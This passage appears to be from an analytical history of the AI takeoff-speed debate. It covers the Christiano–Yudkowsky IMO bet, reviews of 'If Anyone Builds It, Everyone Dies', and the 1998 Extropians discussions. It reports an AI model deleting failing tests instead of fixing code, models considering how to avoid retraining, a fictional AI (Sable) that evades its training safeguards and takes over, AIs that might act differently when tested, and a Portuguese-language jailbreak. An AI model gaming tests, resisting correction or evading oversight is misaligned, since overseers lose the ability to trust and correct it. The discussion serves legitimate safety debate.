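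These figures allow a rough crux test like the one for his 2019 interview. If he still expected alignment failures to reduce the future's value by about 10%, raising his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50% would add at most 0.2 × (0.10 ÷ 0.30), or about seven percentage points, to that expected loss. His estimate may have changed by 2022, but takeoff speed clearly mattered to him, though it was far from the only thing that did.

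Christiano acknowledged the bet's limits. Theorem-proving had attracted little money, so a jump there would be weak evidence about crowded fields. The field also had hardly any trend to extrapolate, and he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods. He regretted that they hadn't found a disagreement that was relevant to the larger questions.

### Gold in July 2025

Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 out of 42 points in 2024, one point below gold. People had first translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. They solved problem 6, which very few contestants managed. But under Christiano's rule, problem 3 counted as the hardest whenever it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. That was the case in 2024, and the systems didn't solve problem 3.

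In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced scores of 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the minimum for gold. Each company's model solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), OpenAI's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or the internet, and three former medallists graded its proofs. The Olympiad's graders marked Google's answers. Willison (2025) notes that Google used a single model, kept to the allotted time and didn't translate the problems by hand.

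The results met the terms. Before the contest, Christiano had explained how he would judge them in the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He would accept proofs in ordinary language and a company's own grading if it looked defensible. The software and computers had to exist before the contest, nobody could adjust the system after seeing the problems, and it had to settle on one answer by itself. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that such scores mean little without knowing the conditions, because a team could make many attempts and submit only the best. Christiano's rules dealt with much of this, and Google's result is the safer of the two because its answers were officially marked. According to a comment under Christiano's post, Manifold's market on the bet resolved in Yudkowsky's favour, with Christiano's confirmation.

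Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argues in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the five solved problems were all significantly easier than the hardest one Google's AlphaProof system had solved in 2024, and that the sixth was significantly harder. The new models therefore never faced a problem that would have shown whether they were better than AlphaProof.

The way AI won gold was more surprising than its score. Christiano had mainly worried that a specialised theorem prover would win in a year when four solutions happened to be enough. In 2025 gold took five, and language models won it by writing proofs in ordinary language. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's effort, recalled predicting in 2021 that AI would score only 30% on a much easier mathematics benchmark by July 2025, and thinking other forecasters were too optimistic. But the one problem the models did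 not solve was in combinatorics, the area Christiano had expected to be hardest for machines.

Two companies also got the same score within days of each other, using somewhat different methods. This resembles Christiano's crowded field more than Yudkowsky's lone prototype. OpenAI's Noam Brown said that Wei had pursued a research idea few people believed in, which is close to what Thiel means by a secret. But the idea gave OpenAI no visible lead over Google on this test.

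Before the result, Christiano wrote on Manifold that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He also thought that wanting to stay consistent with his early, lower numbers had kept his final estimate down. Yudkowsky had less to revise. He had given 16% because he thought the future was hard to predict, and an unlikely event fits that view without showing that any particular catastrophe is closer. He had already conceded in 2021 that hearing Christiano's 1% made him somewhat less confident in his own number.

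### Revenue, chips and growth

Their other remarks about the near future were less formal, but several are precise enough to check.

Christiano guessed that revenue from Codex, OpenAI's coding model, would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double annually. If it reached $10 million in 2022, it would be $80 million in 2025. By November 2025, Cursor, a code editor built around AI, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each had annualised revenue of about $1 billion or more, according to their makers. Their combined revenue was about 25 times that $80 million, and other companies sold similar tools.

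Yudkowsky had half-offered to bet on "literally anything else but that", and he would have won. He would also have won if coding AI had stagnated, so the result doesn't show that he foresaw the boom. Claude Code went from general release to $1 billion in six months, which looks like the jump in income he thought possible in lightly regulated industries. But GitHub's Copilot had been on sale since 2022, and a series of better products followed it, so programmers experienced something like Christiano's gradual improvement, though much faster than he had guessed.

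Christiano was also wrong about Nvidia. In 2021 he thought that the company sold its GPUs for ten times what they cost to make, and that Google and others would soon erode this markup. He predicted that Nvidia would fall relative to other companies exposed to AI, and accepted the chip manufacturer TSMC as a comparison. From then until the end of 2025, Nvidia's share price rose roughly eightfold and TSMC's about two-and-a-half-fold. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of sales left after production costs, rose from about 65% in its 2022 financial year to about 75% in its 2025 one, which means it sold its products for about four times what they cost to make. Yudkowsky declined to make a counter-prediction, so Christiano's error was relative to the market and doesn't count in Yudkowsky's favor. It does weaken the general claim that heavy investment quickly removes a leader's advantage.

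Christiano did far better on investment. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the four companies planned to spend that much on buildings and equipment, up 77% from $410 billion. Much of this pays for serving customers rather than for research, but a few companies are now spending on the scale that Christiano imagined for the last years before takeoff. Yudkowsky had said that trillions of dollars in AI investment and revenue sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Revenue is still far below trillions. Reuters, citing one source, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

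World output has kept growing at about 3% a year, as Yudkowsky predicted. This is also consistent with Christiano's forecast, which gave only a one-in-four chance of four years of growth above 10% by 2045. Both men's views also allow for AI that is very good at programming but barely shows up in GDP. Yudkowsky had said he could imagine a "super Codex", self-driving cars and a huge industry of AI companions in ten years, all without AGI. He has promised that if AI raises growth to 10%, he will say it sounds like the beginning of Christiano's forecast.

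### Has AI doubled the speed of AI research?

Christiano's milestone was the point where people and AI together make progress twice as fast as people alone. In 2021 Yudkowsky objected that nobody knew how to measure this, and asked what the vertical axis on a graph of progress would be. Christiano suggested tracking how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls, or how quickly results improve for a fixed budget. The objection is still a good one, because the measures available in 2026 give conflicting results.

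Measures of the amount of work AI does have risen steeply. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and the percentages are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

Measures of the resulting AI capabilities have risen much less. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. AI systems did little research at the time, so larger budgets and new training methods probably explain most of that speedup. Epoch's figures to September 2026 show a steady rise of about 14 points a year over the past two years, with no second acceleration. If AI had doubled the speed of the whole field during 2026, and a point on the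 index meant the same throughout, the rate should have moved towards 28 points a year.

A study outside the AI companies shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). This gap would be expected if coding is only part of the job. If AI makes half of a project ten times faster but doesn't speed up the other half, the project takes 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 of the original time, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

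There is evidence on the other side from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It estimates the length of task these systems can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In January 2026 it found that this length had been doubling every 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days over the full series since 2019. Later estimates by others put the doubling time nearer four months, which is still a marked acceleration. But the acceleration started before AI could do much research, and METR considers its measurements of tasks longer than 16 hours unreliable, so they can't show what the strongest recent systems have changed.

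None of this is a sustained doubling, though one could still arrive soon. The order of events fits Christiano's view, since AI is taking over AI research piece by piece while the world goes on. In 2021 Yudkowsky wasn't sure what it meant for AI to do all of the AI research, but he said it sounded like something that happens after the end of the world. AI doesn't yet do all of the research, and his view allows for weak systems that help with it right up to the system that doesn't need help. Christiano also expects progress to speed up sharply once the pace of research has doubled, so a quiet 2026 does less to distinguish their forecasts than it might seem.

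### What was left besides speed

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect that AI will kill everyone. Christiano replied two weeks later with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that powerful AI had a good chance of deliberately and permanently disempowering humanity, and that people might respond uselessly even if they agreed about the danger. He also agreed that most intellectuals greatly overestimate how much time will pass between AI having large effects and the world becoming unrecognisable. He expected this to take years, with a real chance that it would take only months.

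Some of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky concerned speed. He thought that AI would get gradually better at improving itself, and that before any AI could overpower humanity with molecular machines, other AIs would either have transformed research or killed people in more ordinary ways. But many of the disagreements on his list would remain even if the two agreed about speed.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much people can learn before they have to align an AI able to take over. Christiano accepted that the first such AI has to be aligned on the first try, but he thought earlier work would help because researchers can study small-scale versions of the same failures. He worried that nothing forces companies to solve the problem before they go ahead, so he thought the lack of a second chance made the problem much harder for institutions but not nearly so much harder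 for scientists.

Christiano also rejected the idea of a pivotal act. He thought aligned AI could reduce the risk in many less dramatic ways, such as advancing alignment research, demonstrating the danger and doing profitable work that a dangerous AI would otherwise use to grow. He also thought every government would be right to see a company that sought overwhelming power, even for a limited purpose, as a threat.

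Christiano disputed Yudkowsky's claim that people couldn't check an AI's contributions to alignment, arguing that in almost every field it is much easier to recognise good work than to produce it. The Olympiad is a fair example, since a few medallists could grade in hours proofs that hardly anyone could have written. But the systems that wrote those proofs had no reason to deceive the graders, and a mathematical proof is either complete or not, whereas a flawed alignment proposal might look convincing for years.

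Finally, Christiano thought evolution was a weak analogy for training, since people can shape training deliberately. He preferred the comparison with animal breeding that he had used in his 2019 interview. He found it quite plausible that humans bred for friendliness and a willingness to accept correction would have these traits across the whole present range of human ability. Yudkowsky expects such traits to fail beyond that range, once an AI can do things that no one tested during training.

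## The dispute over If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, 2025

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published by Yudkowsky and Soares in September 2025, argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods will kill everyone, and that governments should agree to stop large-scale AI development. Bostrom had argued that people would get only one chance because takeoff would probably be too fast for anyone to catch up or step in. Yudkowsky and Soares also think there is only one chance, but they say this doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. Several critics who are themselves worried about AI thought the argument did. Yudkowsky had already answered "SO WHAT" to a slow takeoff in 2021, but the main dispute over the book was whether his case assumed a fast one.

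### The argument step by step

Peter Wildeford outlined the book's argument in his review. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, quoted the outline with approval in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). The table shortens the outline and marks where a sudden jump in ability could matter.

| Step | Does it need a jump? |
|---|---|
| 1. Superintelligence is possible, and someone will eventually build it | No |
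| 2. Developers grow AI systems through training and can't specify what the systems will value | No, but slow progress might give researchers time to learn how |
| 3. Training for general ability gives an AI its own goals, which won't match human values | No, but weaker systems might reveal the problem first |
| 4. Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to gain power and remove threats, including people | No |
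| 5. People get only one chance, because the first failure would be fatal | Disputed |
| 6. Superintelligence therefore almost certainly kills everyone, whoever builds it | Only through steps 2 and 5 |
| 7. Governments should halt large-scale AI development everywhere | Only through step 6 |

Step 5 would be easy to defend if takeoff were sudden. Developers would have a harmless system one week and an unbeatable one the next, and perhaps nothing they had learned from the first would apply to the second. If progress is gradual, Yudkowsky and Soares need another reason to think experience with weaker systems won't be enough. They compare the problem to space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security, where engineers have to get many things right before they find out whether the whole design works.

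### Collier and Harms

In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier called fast takeoff a "key plank" of MIRI's earlier arguments and complained that Yudkowsky and Soares barely mentioned it, although their conclusion still required it. She thought step 5 assumed that present systems differ so much from a superintelligence that studying them can teach us nothing about it. Most researchers in the field expect enough continuity for present work to be useful. If they are right, she argued, people will have more than one chance, even if progress is relatively fast.

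Collier also pointed out that Yudkowsky had expected AI to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it had spent years in that range. This counts against his old forecast but is weaker evidence about the later stage, between the best human researchers and a system that could defeat everyone.

Harms replied that an intelligence explosion is plausible but that the core argument works without one, which he called one of the most useful things he learned from the book. He agreed that going slowly would help, because people would learn from weaker systems, but said they would be learning from failures at an easier task. However many weak systems they correct, they will have had no practice with one strong enough to take over the world, and if they get that one wrong they can't try again.

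He compared the situation to a killer asteroid that astronomers detect late. Engineers would have learned much that was relevant from earlier space missions, but they would still have only one attempt to deflect the asteroid. The work people do now could likewise be relevant but insufficient.

Harms and Collier used "one shot" in different senses. Harms meant that people can fail at most once with an AI that is able to win, which is true by definition. Collier was asking how much people will know by the time they face such an AI. Christiano had drawn the same distinction in his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky. Takeoff speed doesn't change the number of tries, but it probably affects how much people will know by then.

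The asteroid comparison also shows why practice might help less with AI. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small, harmless asteroid and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. That test is good evidence about a dangerous asteroid because asteroids don't behave differently when they are being tested, as an AI might. One commenter on MIRI's work compared the problem to a satellite with a "test mode" and a "launch mode" that run different code, whose engineers can test only the first and launch only the second.

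### What Collier withdrew

In the comments under Harms's reply, Collier agreed that she should have been more careful with the word "FOOM", which she had used in an earlier version of the review. She had tried in several drafts to distinguish an intelligence explosion, a fast takeoff and a discontinuity, and had chosen the most extreme term. She still thought the book's argument needed "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and earlier systems.

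She thought there was a strong argument that people *might* be safe if progress was gradual, though she didn't claim they would be. She thought this was enough to refute the book's claim that everyone will certainly die. She would have agreed with a book arguing that the chance of everyone dying was unacceptably high.

Collier suspected that their main disagreement was over whether gradual progress gives people more than one chance. She argued that not every misaligned superintelligence could take over the world, because success depends on the world as well as on the AI. She thought there was a wide range of abilities at which AI would surpass human experts but still be unable to defeat humanity alone. For example, the biologists she had asked doubted that an AI could do the bioengineering in MIRI's stories without many rounds of slow laboratory experiments. What people and other AI systems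 did while AI was in that range would affect the outcome.

Harms conceded that the book doesn't prove that superintelligence would certainly kill everyone, and said that nobody can know exactly how good alignment research will be when someone first builds it. He thought their most promising double crux was how easily a misaligned superintelligence could take over. This question is mainly about how far intelligence can substitute for experiments and resources, but it overlaps with speed because an AI that has to wait for laboratories and factories gives people more time.

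### Is the book's own story a jump?

Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about Sable, an AI belonging to a fictional company named Galvanic. According to Harms, they made Sable unable to improve itself much until well after it had disempowered humanity, to show that their argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion.

Collier thought the story still contained a jump. Galvanic's engineers set Sable to think for sixteen hours overnight. During the run it realises that it wants new skills, steers its own training to acquire them, and finds a way round the training meant to stop it escaping. Within months it takes over the world.

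Another commenter corrected several details. Engineers designed Sable to reason in strings of numbers instead of English; Sable did not choose this itself. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that real models had thought about avoiding retraining as early as 2024. The commenter also argued that Sable's three technical advances improve it about as much as real models had improved in a single generation, when developers added tools, trained models to reason through hard problems, and used other models to generate training data.

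These corrections show that Sable's abilities have precedents, but a third commenter noted that they don't resolve Collier's main objection. During a single run, Sable starts to think in new concepts, its overseers' monitoring tools stop working, and Sable becomes more capable. Its overseers experience a sudden change even if the inputs to Sable grew smoothly.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a real example of safeguards failing in this way. Companies trained early chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, but in 2024 users found that asking in Portuguese helped them get round the refusals. The training had taught the models not to share the recipe in English, but it had not removed the knowledge. Similarly, an alarm that detects thoughts about gods throwing lightning might miss the same thought expressed in terms of electricity.

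The example supports the claim that safeguards fail in situations their designers didn't test. It also supports Collier, because people discovered the gap, survived, and could train the next model in Portuguese. Sable's overseers could do the same only if they noticed the failure before the AI did too much harm, which is unlikely when it runs unsupervised for sixteen hours.

### The three-year window

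Buck Shlegeris had raised a similar objection in August 2025, just after MIRI published *The Problem*, a summary of its case. Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, which studies how to get useful work safely out of AI systems that may be plotting against their developers. *The Problem* forecast an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. It also claimed that once AI can do something at all, it very soon does it far better than any human.

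A critic replied that this was false for chess, Go, mathematics, essay writing and programming. Harms agreed that the sentence was exaggerated. He suggested saying instead that AI usually overtakes human professionals within a handful of years of becoming competitive, and asked whether the main point would still hold.

Shlegeris thought the change complicated the argument a great deal. If AI systems roughly as good as people at programming, research and computer security exist for several years before superintelligence, then superintelligence arrives in a world unlike the present one. By then:

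- most people will have seen that AI is a serious matter;
- researchers will have been able to study how misaligned systems behave, and which remedies work;
- human-level AI will have done some of the alignment research;
- companies may be using it to guard against stronger systems.

These systems would bring their own risks, but he thought people could probably control them. As he read it, MIRI's argument is much more convincing if superintelligence arrives in a world like today's, and he thought MIRI hadn't justified that assumption.

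Harms asked whether three years of working with near-human AI would change the conclusion. Shlegeris replied that such a window made it much more complicated to say whether AI would take over, and that after working through it he thought a takeover was three times less likely. Elsewhere in the discussion he put his overall probability of a takeover at about 35%.

These two numbers allow a rough crux test. Suppose that superintelligence comes either suddenly or after a three-year window, and that the window divides the risk by three. If *p* is the probability of a sudden arrival and *x* is the risk after a window, then:

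0.35 = p × 3x + (1 − p) × x, so x = 0.35 ÷ (1 + 2p)

Shlegeris didn't give *p* in that exchange, so the table tries several values.

| Probability of a sudden arrival | Risk after a three-year window | Risk after a sudden arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29% | 88% |
| 25% | 23% | 70% |
| 50% | 18% | 53% |
| 75% | 14% | 42% |

If he thought a sudden arrival was 25% likely, becoming certain of one would double his estimate of the risk from 35% to 70%. Speed is therefore a crux for him. But at every value of *p* the risk after three years' warning stays above 11%, so he would remain very worried even if he were certain of getting that warning.

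This assumes he was comparing the window with a sudden arrival. He may instead have meant that a window makes a takeover a third as likely as MIRI claims. A third of MIRI's near-certainty is about 33%, close to his overall estimate of 35%. In that case, the comparison is weaker evidence of how speed affects his own estimate.

Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives odds for a related gap, between AGI and an AI that could achieve a century of technological progress in one year if it controlled its own laboratories and factories. It puts a 25% chance on the gap lasting less than two years, 50% on less than ten, and 75% on less than fifty. On these odds, the gap would probably be longer than the window Shlegeris discussed. But an AI might be able to take over long before it could make progress that fast, so the useful part of the gap could be much shorter.

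### Dragons

In the same discussion, Yudkowsky denied that gradual progress solves the problem of the first critical try. He asked readers to imagine raising a dragon that will one day be strong enough to burn down their city. They can gain experience with the baby dragon, but eventually they have to rely on that experience with an adult that will kill them if they have misunderstood something. He argued that the problem is the same whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to mature, and even if there are a hundred dragons with different owners.

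Shlegeris agreed that no plan removes all the risk, but said Yudkowsky needed to show that the lessons would *probably* fail to carry over. A machine that works in America usually works in Australia, even if nobody has tested it there. In his view, what matters is how the new situation differs from the old one.

Shlegeris distinguished the point at which AI systems start wanting to take over from the point at which they are able to. If they become much better than people at everything long before they want power, people can use them to help with alignment. If they want power long before they could win, researchers can catch them plotting and test remedies. The worst case is when both changes happen at about the same time. He saw no strong reason to expect that, though it becomes more likely if progress is very rapid.

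If the two points are a fixed amount of progress apart, faster progress leaves less time between them. For example, a gap of two years at the present rate would give people only about ten weeks to use it if progress became ten times faster.

Yudkowsky answered with a hypothetical, using illustrative numbers, in which two dozen things change between systems whose failures people can observe and survive and systems whose failures kill them. People see early signs of twelve changes, and careful researchers imagine and test for six more, but nobody foresees the remaining six. Two thirds of the solutions survive those six changes, but the rest fail and everyone dies.

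A commenter objected that this follows only if every solution has to work. Suppose there are three safeguards, each with an independent two-thirds chance of holding. If people need all three, their chance of survival is (2/3)³, or 30%. If any one is enough to catch the AI, their chance is 1 − (1/3)³, or 96%. The real chance probably lies between these figures, since a clever AI would look for a weakness that all the safeguards share.

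Yudkowsky also noted that developers were already failing, since Anthropic's Sonnet model sometimes deleted tests its code had failed instead of fixing the code. Shlegeris replied that people had predicted this kind of cheating years earlier, and that it seemed to have become less common as techniques improved, even though models had become more capable. He added that AI companies would probably be far more reckless than his argument allowed for. He was disputing only the claim that people couldn't learn by trial and error.

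Yudkowsky saw this recklessness as part of his case. He doubted that society would look for every problem and wait for tested solutions, and he didn't think two extra years would save a company that tried. He could therefore grant Shlegeris the three-year window and still expect catastrophe. They still disagreed mainly about how well lessons carry over and how carefully institutions would behave.

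### Leaving the window out

Another participant, who had worked on *The Problem* and defended it, said that the distinction between fast and slow takeoff didn't matter for what people should do, and that explaining it only to add that both cases probably end the same way would waste space in a short introduction. Shlegeris compared this to warning that an enemy will invade America on the east coast when you don't know which coast it will choose. Your advice to enlarge the army may be the same either way, but people who think the west coast is more likely can't properly judge your argument.

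His complaint is fair, because for many readers the years with human-level AI are the main reason for hope, but it doesn't show that MIRI's conclusion is wrong. The other participant had a separate reason for discounting those years. The hopeful stories about how people might use them, such as getting weakly superhuman AI to solve alignment, all seemed unlikely and would probably fail together, so adding up their separate chances would exaggerate the hope.

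One critic put the chance that AI systems won't scheme until somewhat after they surpass the best human experts at nearly everything at about 60%. The critic gave about a 35% chance that this will happen and that people will also have enough time to hand alignment work over to such systems successfully. If the first condition holds, the chance of the second is therefore about 58%. Takeoff speed mainly affects the second condition, since people need time to set the AI systems to work and check the results.

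The choice of policy also depends on these estimates. The other participant asked whether it was better to improve the odds in worlds with a three-year window or to try to bring about a pause. Similarly, Collier said the book's proposal to monitor anyone who owns more than eight of the best 2024 GPUs came from a picture of the danger in which other systems can't monitor or resist a single superintelligence. Harms denied that the argument needed a single AI, quoting a passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares say they could have told the story with thousands.

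### MacAskill

The philosopher Will MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, was disappointed by the book for reasons close to Collier's. He argued that developers can test AI systems in many different situations before relying on them. He also thought a global halt was extremely unlikely, might help lagging companies catch up, and distracted people from more practical measures.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that Yudkowsky and Soares consider present alignment work insufficient, not irrelevant, and he took MacAskill to be fairly content with how things were going. Shlegeris challenged this reading, Bensinger accepted that he had been overconfident, and MacAskill then confirmed that it misrepresented him. MacAskill wanted governments to monitor computing power, worried about AI speeding up AI research, and favoured many measures at once. He put the risk of a catastrophic takeover between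 1% and 10%. He asked how, if the claim was only that present work is insufficient, anyone could be so confident that no measure short of a worldwide halt, even with help from AGI, would make a meaningful difference.

MacAskill was unusually explicit about speed. His best guess was that once AI fully automates AI research, one year would bring as much progress as three to five years do at the present rate. He put the probability of a much larger intelligence explosion at 10–20%. He thought differing views on speed might explain much of the difference in optimism between him and people such as Carl Shulman, who agrees with him about the general strategy.

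Near the middle of MacAskill's ranges, the overall risk is 5% and the chance of a very large explosion is 15%. The risk given such an explosion can then be at most 0.05 ÷ 0.15, or 33%. If he became certain of such an explosion, his estimate could rise more than sixfold and still be far below that of Yudkowsky and Soares. Speed may explain why MacAskill is more optimistic than Shulman, but it can't explain most of his disagreement with the book.

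Testing whether an AI would seize power is difficult at any takeoff speed. Researchers can simulate a situation where it seems able to do so, but a very capable AI might recognise the simulation. MacAskill's argument about testing is strongest for systems that can't yet tell a simulation from reality.

### No decisive system

A commenter under Harms's reply rejected the "it" in the book's title because they expected successive AI systems to take on more and more control, with no single release that people had to align perfectly. They thought companies would release imperfect systems, see what went wrong and fix it in the next version, as Microsoft did after its Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, was openly hostile to users.

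The commenter compared this with genetically engineering humans. Each generation might be somewhat cleverer and healthier than the last, until engineered people surpassed ordinary ones in every respect. They would probably acquire most of the wealth and power through ordinary careers and elections, and at some point they could seize the rest by force. But nobody could name the generation in which engineers created "the superhuman".

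Others answered that the argument needs only some point after which people can't correct a mistake, whether or not they recognise that point when it comes. People might also lose control long before any open takeover. One of them noted that far less of the stock market's value had depended on AI five years earlier, and that other commenters were now citing this value as a reason not to ban further development. Each year of gradual adoption could make correction more expensive. Another pointed out that well-behaved systems would have to compete with the rest, which is difficult if good behaviour makes them less useful.

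This is close to Christiano's 2019 account of how people might lose control without a sudden takeover. If control passes slowly, people have many chances to correct individual systems, but the overall transfer may still be impossible to reverse. Removing the jump from step 5 changes how catastrophe would happen and probably makes it less likely, but someone who thinks institutions will keep missing those chances can still expect catastrophe.

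### A jump from a new kind of AI

Much of the gradualist case in 2025 relied on language models, which had improved fairly predictably and whose worst behaviour companies had often corrected. Steven Byrnes, who studies how a brain-like AI might work, argued in his 2025 essay *Foom & Doom* that the dangerous AI will be a different kind. He doubts that language models will reach superintelligence. He expects somebody to discover a learning algorithm more like the human brain's, and the resulting systems to go very quickly from seeming unimportant to being superintelligent.

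Byrnes's scenario resembles the "brain in a box" scenario that Garfinkel had criticised, but Byrnes gives a reason why a long and visible history of AI progress might not rule it out. On his view, language models behave somewhat like people largely because they learn to imitate human writing, and a system that learned mainly in some other way might not have that advantage. This gives him a separate reason to expect alignment to be hard, which a slower takeoff would not by itself remove.

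A commenter under Harms's reply described how such a jump might happen. A company builds a data centre with a million GPUs to train language models, and progress stalls. Two to five years later, somebody works out the brain's algorithm and runs it on all that hardware. Or an AI already smarter than any human finds the algorithm itself and improves enormously within days or weeks. The commenter didn't think this made doom more likely than not, but considered it a specific danger to plan for.

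The reply was that new methods take time to scale. Companies needed about two years to expand training on problems with checkable answers to the scale of the older training on text. AGIs would work faster, but they might hesitate to build a successor whose goals they couldn't be sure of, for the same reason people should. They could only hold back if they were in charge of the decision, and the commenter expected them to be tools that optimise whatever design their developers give them.

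## Whether the question was found independently

At least one of Hanson, Yudkowsky and Christiano took part in every main debate so far except Bostrom's book, and Bostrom thanked all three in its acknowledgements. The debates are clearly connected, but it is still an open question how far back the issue of speed goes and whether people outside this group also arrived at it.

### Good, Vinge and the mailing list

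In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century. In the passage that later writers quote, he does not say how long the explosion would take.

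The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted Good's passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and predicted that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He thought progress might then run away "in the blink of an eye". He reasoned that animals mostly adapt at the pace of natural selection, whereas humans can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that did this faster still would widen the gap again.

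This supports the claim that progress would speed up, but doesn't show that the change would take days instead of decades. For an account of major changes within hours, Vinge referred readers to Greg Bear, another science-fiction writer. Vinge also imagined that the event might surprise the researchers responsible, who would protest that they had only been adjusting some parameters. Yudkowsky and Soares's story about Sable is similar.

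Five years later, members of the Extropians email list, which was about how technology might take people beyond human limits, spent two weeks discussing Vinge's idea. Bostrom took part, and so did Hanson and Yudkowsky, who argued there about big and small insights a decade before Overcoming Bias.

Hanson wanted to know exactly what Vinge was claiming about the rate of progress. In posts selected from the list by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he made two objections to the idea that progress speeds up with the processors doing the thinking. Growth had accelerated enormously over the previous hundred thousand years although human brains ran no faster, and computers had become far quicker over the past century without much increase in growth. Hal Finney, a programmer, suggested that total computing power might matter more. Within a few decades computers would do more computing than all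 human brains together, and if they could solve problems as well as people, progress might rise to match. Hanson answered that this gave a doubling time of perhaps two years, which he doubted was fast enough for Vinge. (On Christiano's later definition, an economy doubling that fast could still be in the middle of a slow takeoff.)

Vinge's reply, which Hanson forwarded to the list on 16 September 1998, contains an early dated use of "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff". In *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) listed three possibilities: a hard takeoff, a soft takeoff, or no singularity. He didn't define the terms, so he probably expected readers to understand them. He thought the most likely outcome was "very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution", meaning that superhuman intelligence would emerge suddenly from many small linked systems rather than one machine. He thought the second most likely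 was no singularity, because people would never learn to manage very complex software.

Hanson gave up on getting Vinge to defend his views, complaining that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon superhuman intelligence would arrive and how fast change would be afterwards, but wouldn't elaborate on them. Two days later he turned to Yudkowsky, whose argument was the closest thing he had seen to a coherent case for explosive growth. This argument was an early version of the model of computers researching computers that Yudkowsky used again in 2008.

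Hanson tested the model against history. If the time needed to double computer performance depended on how much thinking went into it, the growing number of hardware researchers should already have shortened that time. He didn't think that doubling the number of researchers next year would halve the doubling time. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the model as an illustration of positive feedback, not a technical argument, and that it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and, above all, improvements in the quality of thought. He also believed that with as much computing power as a human brain and the resources of a Manhattan Project, he could build an AI of superhuman scientific ability within five years, and that the singularity would follow between one hour and one year later.

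That evening Yudkowsky posted a parody in the style of the King James Bible, in which the singularity appears to each man according to his profession. Vinge, the mathematician, sees something that makes all models fail. Hanson, the economist, sees rapid change at a "knowable pace, like all other revolutions". Yudkowsky, who calls himself a cognitive engineer, sees the power of intelligence. Each has only an amateur's grasp of the others' subjects and trusts his own most, and they are still debating when the parody ends. This is a fair description of what happened next, as they shared a question that Vinge had made prominent and each answered it from his own training.

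By 2005 people in these circles also agreed on why takeoff speed mattered. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) defined a soft takeoff as one that takes years, perhaps with a beginning and end that people dispute. A hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours and have no obvious precursors. He saw many reasons to be hopeful about a soft takeoff, but compared a hard one to an avalanche or an earthquake, quite possibly beyond any rational planning. He favoured using computers to improve people's thinking, partly because researchers might then keep up as the runaway approached. So three years before Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate on Overcoming Bias, Vinge had already argued that a slower takeoff gives people time to respond.

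The terms had also spread beyond the mailing list. *Better word than "singularity"*, a blog post written after Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, proposed renaming the singularity "the takeoff", on the grounds that people who studied the subject already spoke regularly of hard and soft takeoffs. LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff* lists Yudkowsky's 2008 post "Hard Takeoff" as further reading, along with work by Vinge, Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel.

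### From one debate to the next

Each later debate has at least one documented link to an earlier one.

| Debate | Link to earlier debates |
|---|---|
| Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008 | Both had argued about speed on the Extropians list in 1998 |
| Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Bostrom took part in the 1998 discussion, used arguments from both sides of the 2008 debate, and thanked both men |
| Christiano's essay, 2018 | Bostrom had thanked Christiano four years earlier, and the essay opens with an existing dispute |
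| The four interviews, 2019 | Christiano and Hanson were two of the four, and Bergal treated takeoff speed as a "classic" axis of disagreement |
| MIRI's conversations, 2021 | Ngo had written about Christiano's essay and asked Yudkowsky to answer it |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 2025 | Yudkowsky co-wrote the book, and Collier measured it against MIRI's earlier case for a fast takeoff |

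Some people in the background also link these debates. Carl Shulman wrote guest posts during the 2008 debate, including one on brain emulation and hard takeoff, and joined the 2021 conversations. MIRI published the 2008 debate as a book a year before *Superintelligence* appeared, and the book listed Hanson as a research associate of Bostrom's institute.

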